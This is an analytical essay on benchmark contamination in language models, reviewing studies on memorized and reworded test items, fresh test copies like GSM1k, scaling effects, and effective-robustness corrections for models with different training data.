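Memorizing a fraction c of the test raises a model's measured accuracy by c(1 − a), where a is its true accuracy, so a more accurate model gains less from the same amount of memorization. A model with a true accuracy of 50% gains 5 points from memorizing 10% of the test, while one at 95% gains only 1.5 points from memorizing 30%.

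Finding c is difficult because a search of the corpus counts the items a model could have memorized, which may be far more than it actually memorized.

### Searching open corpora for test text

In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a compressed index of 46 terabytes of web text and searched it for items from 24 benchmarks. They cut each item into overlapping strings of 50 characters and called the item "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings appeared somewhere in the corpus. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for six of the benchmarks. DCLM-baseline is filtered from about a decade of Common Crawl, and the last two columns each cover a single unfiltered crawl from early 2025.

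| Benchmark | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | Crawl 2025-05 | Crawl 2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 1.5 | 32.3 | 5.4 | 9.5 |
| MMLU | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| MBPP (short programming problems) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A language model classified the contaminated benchmark items by what had leaked. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of these items appeared with the question and correct answer exactly as in the benchmark, and 10.9% appeared without the answer.

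SQuAD's 40.1% is the highest figure but also the least alarming, because the team searched only for the passages in reading-comprehension tests. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy, so they can appear in the pretraining data without SQuAD's questions.

BOSS uses SQuAD as its ID test, so a model pretrained on the SQuAD passages might have an inflated ID score, which would make the gap too large. But Yuan and colleagues describe one of the three OOD sets as adversarial questions about SQuAD passages, so pretraining on those passages could raise that score too. None of the OOD datasets in BOSS is among the 24 benchmarks in the search, so the net effect on its gaps is unknown.

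The contrast between ARC-Easy and HellaSwag may be relevant to the loss curves of models pretrained on FineWeb-Edu, where the gap on ARC-Easy shrank as models improved and the gap on HellaSwag barely moved. FineWeb-Edu, like DCLM-baseline, comes from Common Crawl. If it also contains many ARC questions, some of the shrinkage could be because larger models remember them better. Xu and colleagues did not search FineWeb-Edu, so this is only a possibility.

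### Reworded test items

An exact search misses paraphrased test questions. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such "semantic duplicates" in all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, an open model. For each test problem, they retrieved the passages closest in meaning, then asked a language model whether learning to solve one would be enough to solve the other.

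They report duplicates for every problem in MBPP and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. The best standard decontamination method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates, and every method removed less than 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates.

The team calls its prevalence figures lower bounds, which seems too confident. The judge compared each problem with 100 passages from each of five datasets, and in a manual check it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. At that rate, 500 comparisons would produce about 27 false matches per problem. A stronger model rechecked the matches, so the figures depend on how many false matches it caught.

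It is also debatable whether a model gains an unfair advantage when an MBPP problem appears in its pretraining data. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a stock exercise that people practise as part of learning to program.

The team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around short stories, and tested it on both halves. Exact and reworded copies each raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves. Training on passages that were close in meaning but not duplicates barely changed accuracy. On MBPP, reworded copies added two points on the problems they came from and seven on the others.

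Olmo 3 had therefore learned something that applied to new items. But its scores on related benchmarks mostly did not rise, so what it learned looks closer to familiarity with a benchmark than to a general skill. The evidence is weakest for MuSR, because the related benchmark was so hard that Olmo 3 scored only 28%, close to the 24% or so expected from guessing.

Scores on unseen MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 points at a contamination rate of 4 items in 10,000, which is the team's estimate of the natural rate. However, the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR in the data it searched, so that estimate must come from other benchmarks.

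### A fresh copy of a known test

If researchers cannot search the training data, they can write new questions in the style of an old test. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k works only if the two sets are equally hard. Other annotators, shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem, identified the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 GSM1k problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier.

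Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2 scored 6% lower but still solved over half of GSM1k.

There is no domain shift between the two sets. If a study used GSM8K as its ID test and another mathematics test as its OOD test, several points of inflated ID score could therefore look like a loss of robustness.

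Memorized test items seem to explain only part of the drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on data resembling the benchmark or chose the checkpoint that scored best on it.

A small drop also does not prove that a model has not memorized the test. The best models scored over 95% on GSM8K. If a model's true accuracy were 95%, memorizing half of the test would raise its score by only 2.5 points. GSM1k also copies GSM8K's style, so a model that had trained on thousands of similar problems would do well on both tests, and the familiarity that Spiesberger and colleagues describe would not show up as a drop.

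### Datasets released before and after the data was collected

Li and Flanigan used release dates instead. They tested 12 models from 2020 to 2023 on 16 classification datasets and checked whether each model beat a baseline that always gives the most common label. Of the 192 pairs of model and dataset, 136 involved a dataset released before the model's training data was collected, and 56 involved one released afterward. Models beat the baseline significantly more often on the earlier datasets. The accuracy of fine-tuned models did not correlate with release date, so the later datasets were not harder for them.

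Their best-known result covers 51 pairs of a model and a later dataset for which they could not get the model to produce examples of the task. The model did significantly better than the baseline in only one pair, which would suggest that zero-shot classification hardly worked without contamination.

That reading is too strong. Four weak models with training data from 2020 or earlier account for half of the 56 later pairs. The five pairs that Li and Flanigan excluded all involve later OpenAI models, which were the strongest in the study. They excluded these pairs because the models could write examples of the task when asked. The examples did not have to match real ones, so a model that understood the instruction could have invented them. The exclusion may therefore have removed the cases in which zero-shot prompting worked.

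The comparison within each model is better evidence because it holds the model's ability fixed. There, results were also better on the earlier datasets. Between two versions of GPT-3, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 and fell on later ones, which general improvement would not explain.

Both OpenAI models that Yuan and colleagues tested on BOSS could produce examples of SST's two-label version. This is reason to suspect, but not proof, that the SST test in BOSS was not zero-shot for them.

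### Whether larger models memorize more

In controlled experiments, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*) pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of competition mathematics. With ten copies or fewer, scores stayed close to those of models trained without the test. At about 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum.

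For any given number of copies, larger models gained more, even though the copies made up a smaller share of their training text. Each model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so a hundred copies came to about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's.

The gain was pure memorization, since accuracy fell back to about zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. Olmo 3, by contrast, improved on items it had not seen, perhaps because it was already a capable seven-billion-parameter model, while Schaeffer's models could solve almost no MATH problems on their own.

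*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) also reports that the effect of contamination grows with model size, in models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, studied models of up to four billion parameters. The larger models memorized more after supervised fine-tuning, and after reinforcement learning they generalized more from the leaked material to other problems.

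Further training on new text can reduce the score inflation caused by test text in the pretraining data. Kocyigit and Yildirim put five copies of two tests into the first two billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run, and by the end the inflation could be close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that continued training on new text weakened the effect of contamination, and that larger models lost their advantage more readily.

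These results make it hard to predict what happens in a commercial model hundreds of times larger. Such a model can memorize more, but it is also trained on far more other text, and its score on an easy test has little room to rise. The risk of mistaking memorization for robustness is greatest on hard public tests, where memorized answers can raise a score the most.

### Effective robustness with more than one familiar test

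Contamination affects specific test items. A wider problem is that models with different pretraining data do not share an ID test. Taori and colleagues found that the most accurate image models with positive effective robustness had mostly trained on much more data than the baseline models, although more data did not always help. The larger training sets may have covered a wider range of pictures.

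Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, using newer ImageNet-style pictures as the OOD test. The YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ID test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when YFCC was. A model does relatively badly on an ID test that does not match its training data, so the line relating ID to OOD scores predicts too low an OOD score and the model appears to do better than expected.

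Their correction predicts the OOD score from both ID tests at once:

logit(OOD) = w₁ × logit(ID₁) + w₂ × logit(ID₂) + b

The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting a plane to many models, including some trained on mixtures of the two datasets. Effective robustness is then a model's distance above this plane instead of above a line.

The invented prompted model scored 80% on reviews and 75% on tweets, five points above its prediction. Suppose its pretraining data was full of forum posts, and it scores 81% on a sentiment test of forum posts. A classifier fine-tuned on reviews also scores 80% on reviews but only 72% on forum posts. The plane predicts the logit of tweet accuracy from the logits of the other two accuracies, with weights of 0.4 for reviews and 0.5 for forum posts and a constant of −0.18. It predicts 70% on tweets for the classifier and 75% for the prompted model,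 so the prompted model's effective robustness falls from five points to zero.

The real results were similar. Averaged over four OOD tests, the effective robustness of models trained on LAION, another collection of captioned images, fell from 5.96 points to 0.00, and that of YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77. On one test of artistic renderings, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in OOD accuracy among the ImageNet and LAION models, and accuracy on the two ID tests together explained 98%.

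The LAION models still have an advantage in OOD accuracy, but it goes along with being good at LAION-like images. The advantage therefore looks like a gain in coverage rather than a special ability to handle unfamiliar pictures.

All of these experiments used image models, and Shi and colleagues leave language to future work. The method also assumes that the two ID tests resemble each other more than either resembles the OOD test. For a language model pretrained on most of the public web, it is hard to say what a matching ID test would be, or which tests would still be OOD.

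### Removing text and retraining

The most direct way to test whether a model handles tweets because it has read tweets would be to remove all tweets and similar text from its pretraining data, retrain it, and test it on tweets again. Removing just the copies of test items is easier, but it tests only whether seeing those items helped the model.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) examines the link between a corpus's vocabulary and a model's accuracy on benchmarks. Copied test questions could create this link by themselves, so the researchers deleted every row of a 630-million-row web corpus that shared a run of 13 words with any of 12 benchmarks, about 0.13% of the total. They then used several selection rules to choose training text from the remaining rows and retrained a 1.34-billion-parameter model on each selection.

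They conclude that contamination does not explain why their filter produced a better model than random selection. Their evidence is convincing for verbatim copies but less so for reworded ones, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that a 13-word match would remove only 6% of the duplicates of CodeForces problems and 0.1% of those of MBPP problems. The deletion also left any text that resembled the benchmarks without copying them, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy depends on coverage.

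The evidence on coverage comes mainly from models trained on images and captions. Fang and colleagues concluded in 2022 that pretraining data determined the robustness of such models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues read that work as evidence for more diverse data, and their experiments showed that data determines the loss curves of language models. Neither finding shows how accurately a language model would label tweets if its corpus contained no tweets.

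### What closed training data hides

Without access to the training data of commercial models, outsiders cannot calculate c, choose in-distribution tests that match that data, or distinguish better generalization from wider training coverage and leaked test items.

Release dates are an imperfect substitute because developers can receive test text before it is published. The FOMC team tested OpenAI's models on its dataset of central-bank statements before releasing it. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used those inputs to update the models, which did unusually well on the dataset. Even the GSM1k team had to send its unpublished problems to commercial developers to test closed models. The team assumed that the developers would not train on the problems but could not check.

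Contamination can also pass from one model to another. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations, could produce examples of several tasks that LLaMA could not. However, LLaMA had no instruction tuning, so it may have failed to follow the request. An audit of LLaMA's pretraining data alone would miss anything Vicuna learned from the ChatGPT conversations.

Publishing the data lets other people find such errors, though it does not prevent them. Olmo 3's developers had screened their data for test items, but Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic test, in the data used for reinforcement learning. The developers had been reporting scores on that test and have since corrected the error.
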